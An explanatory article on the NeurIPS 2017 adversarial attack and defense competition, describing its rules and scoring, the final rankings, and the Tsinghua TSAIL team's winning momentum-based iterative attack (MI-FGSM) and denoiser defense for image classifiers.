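# Tsinghua's victory in the NeurIPS 2017 adversarial attack and defense competition

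## The contest: adversarial images, three tracks and how entries were scored

Google Brain, a deep-learning research group at Google, ran an adversarial attack and defense competition in 2017 for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Two of its three tracks were for programs that alter images so that classifiers mislabel them, and the third was for classifiers meant to withstand such images. A team from Tsinghua University in Beijing came first in all three.

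The team competed as TSAIL, the name of a machine-learning group at the university. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow et al., 2018), the report by the organizers and several of the top teams, lists the team's members as Yinpeng Dong, Fangzhou Liao, Ming Liang, Tianyu Pang, Jun Zhu and Xiaolin Hu. The conference still used the abbreviation NIPS in 2017, so papers from those years refer to the "NIPS 2017" competition.

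### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "panda". In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that a change too slight for a person to notice can make a neural network return a wrong label. They found such a change for every picture they tried, and called the altered pictures adversarial examples. Random noise is much less effective. In their test on handwritten digits, networks correctly classified about half of the digits under noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, but none of the adversarial digits, which were far less distorted.

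*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributed the weakness to the way small changes add up. A unit in a network multiplies each input by a weight and sums the products. If someone shifts each of *n* inputs by a small amount ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have an average size of *m*, the sum moves by ε*mn*. Even when ε is small, this total can be large, because *n* is large for a photograph. The contest's images measured 299 by 299 pixels in three colors, or 268,203 numbers that could be changed, according to the organizers' instructions as reproduced in *targeted adversarial training*, a participant's public code repository.

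The perturbation budget, ε, is the most an attacker may change any one pixel value on the usual scale from 0 to 255. In mathematical terms, it bounds the L∞ norm of the change, which is the largest single entry. An attacker may alter every pixel as long as no change exceeds ε. The contest used budgets of 4, 8, 12 and 16. Two earlier papers by people who later organized the contest had already used 16 as the maximum. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) explained that people see changes of up to 16 as slight noise, if they see them at all.

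A non-targeted attack succeeds if the classifier returns any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong label chosen beforehand. Non-targeted attacks are much easier than targeted ones on ImageNet, the photo collection used in most of this research, because many of its 1,000 categories are similar. For example, a non-targeted attack succeeds if the classifier mistakes one breed of sled dog for another.

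### Attacks on a model the attacker holds, and on one the attacker does not

In a white-box attack the attacker knows the whole model, including any defense, and can compute which pixel changes will do the most damage. The basic tool is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy derived from their argument about addition:

$$x^{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

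Here *x* is the original picture, *y* its true label and *J* the loss, which measures how wrong the classifier is about *y*. The gradient ∇ₓ*J* gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to raise the loss, and how fast the loss would rise. FGSM uses only the directions and moves every pixel value by the full budget in one step. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to change each pixel value in a photograph of a panda by no more than the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. GoogLeNet, a strong classifier at the time, then labeled the picture a gibbon with high confidence.

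One large step is crude, since the gradient describes the loss only close to the original picture. The iterative version, I-FGSM, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\big)\Big\}$$

The Clip function keeps each pixel value within ε of the original and between 0 and 255. Kurakin and colleagues, who introduced the method, set the step size α to 1 and used just enough steps for a pixel to reach the edge of its budget, which meant 5 steps for a budget of 4 and 20 for a budget of 16. A targeted attack replaces *y* with the chosen label and subtracts the step, which lowers the loss for that label. A closely related method, projected gradient descent, starts from a random point within the budget instead of from the original picture.

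Iteration makes an attack much stronger when the attacker has the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports attacks on Inception v3, a Google image classifier that labels 78% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly. At a budget of 16, a one-step attack aimed at the label with the lowest predicted probability reduced accuracy to 29.5%, and the iterative version reduced it to 0.7%.

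In a black-box attack, the attacker does not know the model's parameters. Some black-box attackers can still send the model images and see its answers, but the contest's entrants could not. They had to rely on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example computed on one model to fool another as well. The attacker computes the example using gradients from a surrogate, a model of their own that stands in for the unknown target. Transfer rates vary widely. When Szegedy and colleagues compared six small digit classifiers, examples built for one network caused another to misread between 2% and 87% of the digits, depending on the pair.

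In the ImageNet experiments, however, Kurakin and colleagues found that iterative examples transferred less well than one-step examples, and they concluded that one-step attacks were the best choice against an unseen model. Entrants in 2017 therefore had to choose between a strong attack that tended not to transfer beyond the surrogate model and a weaker one that transferred better. The Tsinghua team tried to avoid this trade-off by adding a running sum of past gradients to I-FGSM.

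### Adversarial training, the defense to beat

The main defense in 2017 was adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the classifier to label them correctly. In the digit experiments of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, this cut the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio applied the method to ImageNet. They replaced half of the pictures in each training batch of 32 with one-step adversarial versions, generated using the network's current weights. They also chose the budget ε at random for each picture, because a network trained at a single value resisted only that value.

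Accuracy under the one-step attack at a budget of 16 rose from 29.5% to 73.9%, while accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point. Accuracy under the iterative attack rose only from 0.7% to 1.5%. Training on iterative examples did not help either.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that much of the apparent gain against one-step attacks was not real. A network that trains on its own one-step examples can lower its loss by becoming robust. It can also do so by developing a loss surface so sharply curved around each image that the gradient no longer points toward damaging changes, which makes the one-step attack produce weak examples. This second outcome is called gradient masking, and it gives no protection against examples computed on other models. The error rates fit this account. The adversarially trained Inception v3 mislabeled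 26.6% of the one-step examples computed on itself, but about 36% of those computed on undefended models. An undefended network is normally much more vulnerable to examples computed on itself (a white-box attack) than to those computed on other models.

Their remedy, ensemble adversarial training, takes some of the training examples from other, fixed models. The network in training cannot weaken those examples by changing its own loss surface, and they also resemble what a black-box attacker would send. Tramèr and colleagues tested the method with a range of attacks computed on hold-out models, which had played no part in the training, and recorded the worst result. At a budget of 16, an undefended Inception ResNet v2, a larger Google classifier, mislabeled 44.4% of pictures in that worst case. Ordinary adversarial training reduced this to 34.5% and the ensemble version to 27.0%, compared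 with 20.2% on clean pictures. White-box iterative attacks still defeated the ensemble-trained network about as thoroughly as the earlier ones.

No better defense than ensemble training was available for ImageNet at the time. Other researchers had trained classifiers on projected gradient descent with good results, but only on small images. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), published five months after the contest closed, describes the first use of that training on ImageNet, with 53 machines working in parallel. The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 was one of the contest's baselines, and it came first among 70 defenses in the first development round with 95.3%, more than five points ahead of the next entry.

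### Why the organizers held a contest

Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio of Google Brain organized the competition, and the best baseline in each track was a method that one or more of them had published. In the contest report, Kurakin and colleagues argued for a contest on the grounds that defenses are hard to evaluate. Researchers ordinarily measure a machine learning model's error on a test set drawn from the same source as the training data, but an attacker sends inputs from a source that the defender cannot know in advance. A researcher who proposes a defense also picks the attacks to try on it, so high accuracy may only mean that nobody tried the right one. Papers on attacks have a similar problem, since a new attack may look strong because its author set up the opposing defense badly.

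A contest tests each method against opponents its author did not choose. Independent teams build the attacks and defenses, and each team has a reason to win. The organizers considered contest results weaker evidence of robustness than a mathematical proof, which is rarely possible for deep networks, but much stronger evidence than a test that a defense's inventor runs alone.

NeurIPS held competitions for the first time in 2017. According to NeurIPS's *NIPS 2017 Competition Track* (2017), the conference received 23 proposals and accepted five, including this one. The competition offered no prize money, but the top entrants were invited to speak. *Competition I* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2017), the program of the December session, lists Dong, Liao and Pang as the speakers for both the winning attack and the winning defense.

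### Rules, data and schedule

The competition opened on 4 July 2017. Teams could test their programs in three optional development rounds, on 1 August, 1 September and 15 September, but only the final submissions, due on 1 October, counted. Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests, provided the leaderboard and collected the submissions. Teams submitted code rather than images or labels, and the organizers ran it on 100 rented machines in Google's cloud.

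The final round had 91 non-targeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defenses. Participants received 1,000 images for development, and the final test used 5,000 others that the organizers kept secret. The organizers say they collected images that were in no public dataset, labeled them with an existing ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. Tramèr and colleagues, two of whom were organizers, instead describe the test data as a deliberately easy subset of ImageNet. The accounts conflict on where the images came from, but the images were easy to classify. The ensemble-trained baseline labeled 97.9% of the clean ones correctly, compared with about 80% on ImageNet as a whole, so the attacks caused nearly all of the errors in the contest.

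The evaluation ran in a fixed order:

1. The organizers split the images into batches of 100 and drew a budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 at random for each batch.
2. Every attack program received each batch together with its budget and, in the targeted track, a target label for each image. It had 500 seconds per batch, or five seconds per image, to return altered versions.
3. The organizers clipped any returned pixel that exceeded the budget.
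4. Every defense program then labeled every altered image from every attack, under the same time limit.

The time limit mattered more to attackers than to defenders, because each iteration of an attack required a full forward and backward pass through every surrogate network. A team could use its five seconds to run more iterations or to include more surrogates.

### The scoring rule

An attack earned one point each time a defense mislabeled one of its images. In the targeted track the defense had to return the target label. A defense earned one point for each correct label. Dividing by the number of trials gives a score between 0 and 1. For a non-targeted attack *a* and a defense *d* the formulas are

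$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{1}{|D|\,N}\sum_{d \in D}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[\,d(a(I_k)) \neq y_k\,\big]$$

$$\text{score}(d) = \frac{1}{|A|\,N}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[\,d(a(I_k)) = y_k\,\big]$$

where *N* is the number of images, *I*ₖ the *k*-th image and *y*ₖ its true label. The square brackets equal 1 when the statement inside them is true and 0 when it is false. *D* and *A* are the sets of defenses and attacks that got through all of the images without crashing or running out of time. The raw and normalized totals that Kurakin and colleagues publish in the contest report imply that 105 of the 107 defenses and 145 of the 156 attacks met this condition, so the score of a defense rests on 725,000 labeled images and that of an attack on 525,000.

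Both formulas are plain averages over the entries, so an attack earned as much for fooling a weak defense as for fooling the best one. The set *A* includes both targeted and non-targeted attacks, and since the targeted ones were much weaker, including them probably raised every defense's average. After the contest, the organizers also computed worst-case scores, which did not affect the ranking, for each defense against its most damaging attack and for each non-targeted attack against the defense that best resisted it.

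### What entrants could see

Attackers could not inspect or query the defenses, and each attack had to produce its images in a single attempt. The defenders knew just as little about the attacks. If a team put a new filter in front of a familiar classifier, an attack computed on the classifier alone was oblivious, meaning that it did not account for the filter. Entrants did get some information from the development rounds, which returned scores. After the first of these rounds, Tramèr and colleagues also released their leading model publicly, so anyone could compute white-box attacks on it. Most of the top defenses in the final round built on that model.

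The rules thus dealt with one of the two weaknesses in the usual way of testing, since authors no longer chose their own opponents. However, attackers still could not study the models they were attacking. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018), the proposal for a successor contest, addressed this second weakness. It compared the field to cryptography and argued that the real test of a model is how well it withstands attacks designed specifically to break it. The rules in AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)* (2018) let attackers query each model up to 1,000 times per image.

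## What the final scores show

TSAIL won the defense track by 3.0 percentage points and the targeted attack track by 3.3, but it led the non-targeted track by less than half a percentage point. Kurakin and colleagues list raw points beside the normalized scores of the leading entries, so each lead can be counted in images. The margins given here are calculated from those raw points.

### The defense track

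Correct labels are counted out of 725,000. The worst case is accuracy against the most damaging attack, and the time is the median for a batch of 100 images.

| Rank | Team | Score | Correct labels | Worst case | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 0.953 | 691,044 | 11.8% | 51 |
| 2 | iyswim | 0.924 | 669,555 | 25.2% | 126 |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 0.915 | 663,259 | 26.7% | 97 |
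| 4 | erko | 0.912 | 661,172 | 29.2% | 87 |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 0.911 | 660,180 | 6.8% | 129 |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 0.872 | 632,011 | 53.6% | 17 |
| 56 | Best baseline (ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2) | 0.773 | 560,358 | 1.9% | 17 |

TSAIL's defense mislabeled 33,956 images, about 39% fewer than the runner-up's 55,445. Its lead over second place was more than twice the gap between second and fifth.

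The baseline scored 95.3% in August, almost the same as TSAIL's winning score in October. Its score fell after the attackers had two months to improve and could compute gradients on the released network. A score of 95% therefore means little without knowing which attacks the defense faced.

The runner-up, a team from Johns Hopkins University, Baidu and Snap, used that public network and did no training of its own. Its program enlarged each picture from 299 pixels a side to a random size of at least 310, placed it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame of zeros, and flipped it half the time. It did this 30 times per picture and averaged the predictions. The team reasoned that iterative attacks fit their perturbations closely to one network's parameters, so a small shift or change of scale might spoil them. This preprocessing raised the network's score from 0.773 to 0.924.

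Yerkebulan Berdibekov, who competed as erko, took fourth place with an even simpler method. He passed each image through a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of a 2-by-2 window, and averaged the predictions of several adversarially trained classifiers. In his own tests at a budget of 16, an attack computed on four such classifiers fooled their ensemble every time without the filter and 39% of the time with it. The filter did little for classifiers without adversarial training, so he suspected that it was not really removing the perturbation.

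TSAIL's entry averaged the outputs of four classifiers, each preceded by its own denoiser, and still ran in less than half the runner-up's time. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), the team counted this speed as a further advantage over the other leading defenses. The runner-up used only one classifier, so some of TSAIL's three-point lead may come from averaging different networks rather than from the denoisers. The scores can't separate these two effects because the contest tested only complete programs.

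### The non-targeted attack track

Successful trials are out of 525,000, and the worst case is the share of images that fooled the most resistant defense.

| Rank | Team | Score | Successful trials | Worst case | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 0.782 | 410,363 | 13.6% | 423 |
| 2 | Sangxia | 0.777 | 407,849 | 34.1% | 421 |
| 3 | Stanford & Suns | 0.774 | 406,363 | 27.2% | 497 |
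| 4 | iwiwi | 0.769 | 403,715 | 13.5% | 76 |
| 5 | toshi_k | 0.756 | 396,689 | 33.2% | 448 |
| 44 | Best baseline (FGSM) | 0.346 | 181,860 | 1.7% | 17 |

All five leaders more than doubled the baseline's score, but their scores were close. TSAIL beat Sangxia Huang, an engineer at Sony Mobile in Sweden who competed alone, by 2,514 images. That is 0.48 percentage points, or about 24 of the 5,000 images per defense. A slightly different set of defenses could have reversed the order, so the result is weak evidence that momentum is better than the other leaders' methods.

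Huang also ran an iterative attack on several classifiers at once. At each step he made a few versions of the image with small random changes of perspective and averaged their gradients, so that the perturbation would not depend on exact pixel positions. To save time, he dropped undefended classifiers from the later steps, since the attack had usually fooled them within three or four. In his own tests at a budget of 16, the images fooled a hold-out Inception v4 92% of the time and two hold-out ensemble-trained networks 63% and 58% of the time.

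The fifth-placed entrant's attack blurred the gradient before each step, which produced smoother perturbations that transferred better, as toshi-k explains in *Kaggle NIPS Competitions 2017*. Within the time limit, it ran 15 iterations on three classifiers, while TSAIL's ran 10 on eight. Smooth perturbations also worked well against filters such as Berdibekov's. He reported that the best attacks of this type fooled smoothing defenses 50 to 60% of the time.

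The team iwiwi, from the Japanese company Preferred Networks, largely avoided the time limit by training a neural network in advance to turn clean pictures into adversarial ones. The training used eight public classifiers as surrogates and 128 graphics processors. During the contest, the attack needed no repeated gradient steps and took 76 seconds per batch, compared with 423 for TSAIL's. iwiwi finished 1.3 points behind TSAIL. Its images looked oddly flat, with fur and other fine texture canceled out and interlocking shapes added. Many classifiers labeled them "jigsaw puzzle", although the team hadn't trained the network to aim for that label.

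### The targeted attack track

Scores were much lower in this track, where only the chosen label counted.

| Rank | Team | Score | Successful trials | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 0.402 | 211,161 | 392 |
| 2 | Sangxia | 0.369 | 193,606 | 414 |
| 3 | FatFingers | 0.368 | 193,215 | 493 |
| 4 | Anil Thomas | 0.365 | 191,390 | 495 |
| 5 | WNP | 0.348 | 182,666 | 487 |
| 24 | Best baseline (targeted I-FGSM) | 0.200 | 104,881 | 127 |

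TSAIL's lead of 17,555 images in the targeted track is much more convincing than its lead in the non-targeted track. In the targeted track, TSAIL had 9% more successes than the runner-up, while only 0.4 points separated second place from fourth.

It is less clear that the score measures transfer. TSAIL found that its targeted examples did not transfer, so it concentrated on a few public classifiers that other teams were likely to use. The rival FatFingers team tested ten attacks, each computed on one model, and found that they usually produced the chosen label on that model but almost never on another. Sharma, Le and Alzantot, who entered a later contest, concluded in *CAAD 2018* (2018) that the winning attack depended on white-box success against the classifiers that most defenders had built on. Every targeted attack in the 2017 contest also had a worst-case score of zero, meaning that at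 least one defense never returned the target label. A score of 40% therefore reflects how well the team guessed which classifiers the defenders would use and how thoroughly it could break those classifiers in five seconds per image.

TSAIL's method may still deserve credit for the second of these. Huang left his random transformations out of his targeted entry because they sharply reduced its success, even on classifiers he had access to. Comparing the two leading entries in the targeted track is therefore closer to comparing iterative attacks with and without momentum, although the entries also differed in their surrogates and step rules.

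### Averages and worst cases

The winning defense labeled 95.3% of all altered images correctly, but only 11.8% of those from the most damaging attack it faced. Rafael Moraes's defense, which placed 24th, labeled at least 53.6% of the images from every attack correctly.

Because the score is an average over all attacks, a defense can score well and still fail against the strongest ones. With 145 attacks, failing completely against the best one lowers a defense's score by at most about 0.7 percentage points. As a hypothetical example, suppose 130 attacks are weak and 15 are strong. A defense that labels 98% of images correctly against the weak attacks and 10% against the strong ones scores 0.889. A defense that labels 88% and 60% correctly scores only 0.851, although it is far safer against a capable attacker.

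Many of the attacks were weak. At least 54 of the 145 were targeted, since there were only 91 non-targeted entries, and the one-step FGSM baseline outscored about half of those 91. TSAIL's defense made few enough errors that at most 13 attacks can have pushed its accuracy below 50%. But a real attacker would choose one of those and ignore the rest.

Tramèr and colleagues observed that defenses using ensemble adversarial training did better in the worst case, and cited Moraes's entry as the best example. TSAIL's entry also included two ensemble-trained classifiers. The table supports the observation only in part. Moraes applied random perturbations to each image before passing it to the baseline network. Without the random step, that network had a worst-case score of 1.9%, the lowest in the table, so the random step must have contributed a great deal. Attackers did not know about this step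 when they wrote their programs, so 53.6% is not a guaranteed minimum either.

Ranking the five leading non-targeted attacks by their worst-case scores changes the order considerably. Huang comes first with 34.1% and toshi_k second with 33.2%, while TSAIL drops to fourth with 13.6%. One defense labeled more than 86% of TSAIL's images correctly, and no defense did nearly as well against Huang's. A worst-case score depends on a single defense, so this result doesn't make Huang's attack better overall. One participant tried a measure between the overall and worst-case scores, modeled on PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages by the importance of the pages that link to them. Preferred Networks came first on this measure and took that as a sign that its attack was especially effective against the strongest defenses.

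### What a tournament can establish

The contest is good evidence that TSAIL's programs worked against opponents the team had not chosen and on images it had not seen. Few defenses of the period had passed a comparable test. Kurakin and colleagues concluded from the top defense scores that practical systems may be able to achieve reasonable robustness in the black-box case.

That conclusion depends on attackers staying about as good as they were in October 2017. CAAD 2018, the contest that Sharma and colleagues entered, had nearly the same rules, and its entrants could start from the published code of the 2017 teams. It allowed a budget of 32, twice the earlier maximum, and about a fifth of the computing time. In a development round, Sharma and colleagues submitted TSAIL's non-targeted attack with 7 iterations instead of 10, and it came seventh. They then switched to a trained attack network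 like that of Preferred Networks and won the track.

They also ran both attacks against the two best defenses of 2017, using 1,000 development images. TSAIL's attack fooled TSAIL's defense 69.9% of the time and the runner-up's randomized defense 71.5% of the time. The attack network fooled them 100% and 99.9% of the time. The test was unfair to defenses built for perturbations of 16 or less, because the budget was doubled, and the attack's surrogates included two of the four classifiers in TSAIL's entry. Still, the attack network had not been designed around the denoiser, and it defeated a program that had averaged 95% against 145 other attacks.

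The 2017 contest also could not test security against an attacker who knew the defense. In *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, the organizers of the successor contest, including Kurakin, wrote that defending against the general-purpose attacks of 2017 was much simpler than defending against attacks made for a specific model. Their new scoring gave a defense no credit for resisting weak attacks. For each image, they took the smallest perturbation with which any of the five best attacks could fool a model, and the model's score was the median of these values.

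## The momentum attack: how it works and what the team's experiments found

TSAIL based both of its winning attacks on one change to I-FGSM. At each step, the attack follows a running sum of all the gradients so far instead of only the latest one. The team called this attack the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method, or MI-FGSM. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) described it in *Discovering Adversarial Examples with Momentum*, which Dong posted online on 17 October 2017, 16 days after the contest's deadline. A longer version, *Boosting Adversarial Attacks With Momentum* (2018), followed at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference. The attack's inventors ran all the experiments described in this section and chose what to compare the attack with.

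### Adding momentum to the iterative attack

Entrants had to choose between FGSM, which was weak, and I-FGSM, which transferred badly. In its part of the contest report by Kurakin and colleagues, TSAIL compared these failures to underfitting and overfitting. FGSM relies on the loss rising linearly up to the edge of the perturbation budget. This often fails for large perturbations, so the example does not fit even the surrogate well. I-FGSM corrects its direction after every step, but it does so greedily and can end at a point that fools the surrogate only because of some peculiarity of that network. The example then does not transfer to other networks, which lack that peculiarity.

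Momentum addresses a similar problem in optimization, and TSAIL traced the technique to a 1964 paper by Boris Polyak. The optimizer keeps a running sum of past gradients and moves along it, so components that keep changing sign largely cancel out and persistent ones build up.

MI-FGSM starts from the original image with a running sum of zero and divides the budget ε into *T* equal steps. It then repeats the following *T* times:

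1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
2. Divide the gradient by its L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries.
3. Multiply the running sum by a decay factor μ and add the normalized gradient to it.
4. Move each pixel value by ε/*T*, up or down according to the sign of its entry in the running sum.

In symbols, with *g* for the running sum:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x_t, y) \rVert_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \frac{\varepsilon}{T}\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

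Since *T* steps of ε/*T* add up to at most ε, no pixel can exceed its budget, and the attack only has to keep pixel values within the valid range for an image. The loss *J* requires the true label *y*, but the team often used the surrogate's own prediction instead.

The decay factor μ sets how long the sum retains old gradients. If μ is 0, the sum retains no old gradients and the attack is the same as I-FGSM. If μ is 1, the sum counts every gradient equally.

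Step 2 normalizes each gradient because the attack adds gradients together, and the team noticed that their size varied between iterations. Without normalization, one unusually large gradient could outweigh all the others. Normalizing would make no difference to I-FGSM, which uses only the signs of the gradient. The team used the L1 norm but reported that other norms work too.

### A worked example

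This example uses a two-pixel image, a budget of 16, four steps and μ = 1, so each step moves a pixel by 4. The normalized gradients at the four steps are (0.6, 0.4), (−0.3, 0.7), (0.6, 0.4) and (−0.3, 0.7). The example holds them fixed to show the effect of the running sum alone, though in a real attack the two methods would soon reach different images and therefore get different gradients.

| Step | Normalized gradient | Total change, I-FGSM | Running sum | Total change, MI-FGSM |
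|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (+4, +4) | (0.6, 0.4) | (+4, +4) |
| 2 | (−0.3, 0.7) | (0, +8) | (0.3, 1.1) | (+8, +8) |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.4) | (+4, +12) | (0.9, 1.5) | (+12, +12) |
| 4 | (−0.3, 0.7) | (0, +16) | (0.6, 2.2) | (+16, +16) |

I-FGSM moves the first pixel by +4, −4, +4 and −4, which returns it to its original value. It uses only the sign of the current gradient, so it makes no difference that the positive gradients are twice as large as the negative ones. The running sum includes the gradients' sizes, so it stays positive throughout, and the first pixel ends 16 above its original value. The second pixel's gradient never changes sign, so both methods move it by the same amount.

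The attack normalizes each gradient to keep a single large one from dominating the sum. In the same example without normalization, if the second gradient were 100 times as large, at (−30, 70), the first pixel's sum would fall to −29.4 and stay negative. That one step would cause the pixel to end at −8.

### Transfer from a single surrogate

For the published paper, Dong and colleagues used seven public classifiers. Four had ordinary training (Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception ResNet v2 and ResNet-152), and Tramèr and colleagues had hardened the other three with ensemble adversarial training. The team chose 1,000 images from the ImageNet validation set that the classifiers all labeled correctly, so that any error came from the attack. The budget was 16, the iterative attacks took 10 steps, and μ was 1.

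When the team computed adversarial examples on Inception v3 and tried them on Inception v4, FGSM succeeded 28.2% of the time, I-FGSM 22.8% and MI-FGSM 48.8%. Momentum didn't weaken the attack on the surrogate itself, where both iterative methods succeeded almost every time. In most other pairings of surrogate and unseen network, MI-FGSM also succeeded more than twice as often as I-FGSM. It was still weak against hardened networks, and with a single surrogate it fooled the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 less than 16% of the time.

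As the team increased the number of steps from 1 to 10, I-FGSM's success on unseen networks gradually fell, while MI-FGSM's stayed high. The first version of the paper gives error rates, in percent, for longer runs at a budget of 16. In those runs, the team used eight surrogates at once and held out VGG-16 and DenseNet, two classifiers with different designs.

| Attack | Steps | VGG-16 | DenseNet |
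|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 61.6 | 56.2 |
| I-FGSM | 4 | 59.5 | 63.9 |
| I-FGSM | 20 | 42.8 | 46.2 |
| MI-FGSM | 4 | 74.0 | 76.1 |
| MI-FGSM | 20 | 77.9 | 82.9 |

These error rates may include images the networks would have mislabeled anyway, but that affects every row alike. Going from 4 steps to 20 lowered the error rate under I-FGSM by about 17 points on each network and raised it under MI-FGSM by about 4 and 7 points. MI-FGSM's gain was useful in the contest because a team could use its computing time for extra steps without losing transfer.

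The team varied the decay factor μ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, again computing examples on Inception v3. The success rate on each of the three unseen networks rose until μ was near 1 and then fell. The formula suggests that it fell because old gradients gain weight at each step when μ is above 1. At μ = 2, the first gradient outweighs all later ones combined, so the attack tends to keep moving in the direction FGSM would have taken.

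The team also varied the budget from 1 to 40. Success on the unseen ResNet-152 grew roughly linearly for all three attacks, and fastest for MI-FGSM, so an attacker using MI-FGSM can reach a given success rate with a less visible change. On the surrogate, both iterative attacks soon reached 100%, while FGSM became less successful at large budgets, as one would expect if its straight-line assumption was failing.

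### Why momentum helps

Dong and colleagues offered two explanations. The main one is that momentum helps an attack get past poor local maxima. Adversarial examples transfer because different networks learn similar boundaries between categories. But the boundaries are not identical, and around any given image a network may have small exceptional regions where it makes a mistake that other networks do not. A greedy iterative attack can get trapped in such a region. The team argued that a steadier direction carries the image past it.

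As evidence, the team measured the cosine similarity of successive steps, averaged over 1,000 images, and found that it was higher for MI-FGSM than for I-FGSM. Cosine similarity is 1 when two steps have the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. When every pixel moves by the same amount, it equals the share of pixels that keep their direction minus the share that reverse. In the two-pixel example, it is 0 for I-FGSM and 1 for MI-FGSM.

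This is only weak support, because the algorithm makes the steps similar by design. With μ = 1, the tenth gradient is one of ten in the sum and can't change the sum's direction much. The measurement confirms that the steps are steadier, but not that steadiness lets the image escape exceptional regions.

The other, simpler explanation is that steadier steps produce larger perturbations. The budget limits only the largest change to any pixel, so perturbations within the same budget can differ greatly in overall size, or L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In the example, I-FGSM's final change of (0, +16) has an L2 norm of 16, while MI-FGSM's (+16, +16) has one of about 22.6, though both fit a budget of 16. With a step of exactly ε/*T*, a pixel whose change reverses direction even once under I-FGSM can no longer reach the edge of its budget, so momentum uses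 more of the budget.

The perturbation's direction must matter as well as its size. FGSM moves practically every pixel by the full budget, which gives it about the largest L2 norm possible, yet it fooled Inception v4 much less often than MI-FGSM did. The same pattern appeared when the team limited the L2 norm. When examples made on Inception v3 were tested on Inception v4, a single full-length step succeeded 41.0% of the time, the plain iterative attack 39.9% and the momentum version 67.6%.

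It is harder to say how much of the momentum attack's gain over I-FGSM comes from perturbation size, because the team published no comparison with I-FGSM's perturbations enlarged to the same L2 norm.

### Attacking several networks at once

TSAIL's entries also attacked several surrogates together. Following earlier work by Yanpei Liu and colleagues, the team reasoned that an image that fools several networks is more likely to fool another one. Dong and colleagues compared this to training, with the adversarial image as the thing being trained, the surrogates as its training data, and transfer as its ability to generalize. By this analogy, more surrogates should help just as more data helps a classifier.

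The attacker must decide where to combine the networks. A classifier first computes logits, its raw scores for each category. The softmax function turns these into probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the true label. An attacker can average at any of these stages. Liu and colleagues had averaged the probabilities, while TSAIL averaged the logits:

$$l(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, l_k(x), \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1$$

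Here *l*ₖ(*x*) are the logits of the *k*-th network and *w*ₖ is its weight. The attack then treats the average as the output of one large classifier and computes its loss and gradient as usual.

The team's argument for averaging logits is based on the gradients. When the attacker averages the losses, each network's contribution is proportional to its prediction error. If one network gives the true label a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.5, their errors are 0.01 and 0.5, so the second network's gradient counts 50 times as much, even though that network is already close to being fooled and the first is not. Averaging probabilities also leaves the networks with separate errors and uneven influence. Averaging logits produces one combined prediction with one error, which multiplies the average of the networks' gradients. A network whose logits vary over a wider range still has more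 influence.

To test this, Dong and colleagues held out each of the four ordinary networks in turn and attacked the other three together, weighting them equally. These are MI-FGSM's success rates on the held-out network, in percent.

| Hold-out model | Logits | Probabilities | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 87.9 | 83.3 | 81.9 |
| Inception v4 | 81.2 | 77.4 | 72.5 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 76.5 | 73.9 | 70.8 |
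| ResNet-152 | 69.6 | 67.0 | 65.2 |

Averaging the logits worked best every time, but it beat averaging the probabilities by only 2.6 to 4.6 points. In the first version of the paper, however, averaging the losses with a three-step I-FGSM transferred slightly better to VGG-16 than averaging the logits, at 62.4% against 61.2%. The FatFingers team compared only losses and probabilities and found losses better for targeted attacks, whereas TSAIL found probabilities better for non-targeted ones. The best way to combine networks seems to depend on the task, and the choice made a fairly small difference.

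Using several surrogates instead of one made a much larger difference. The next table shows results from two of the team's experiments. Both used Inception v4 as the unseen network and a budget of 16, and the iterative attacks ran for 10 steps.

| Surrogates | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 only | 28.2 | 22.8 | 48.8 |
| Inception v3, Inception ResNet v2 and ResNet-152 | 39.9 | 61.0 | 81.2 |

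With three surrogates, plain I-FGSM transferred far better than FGSM, so the trade-off that motivated the momentum attack had disappeared in this test before the team added momentum. Going from one surrogate to three raised I-FGSM's success rate by 38 points, while adding momentum raised it by 26 points with one surrogate and by 20 with three.

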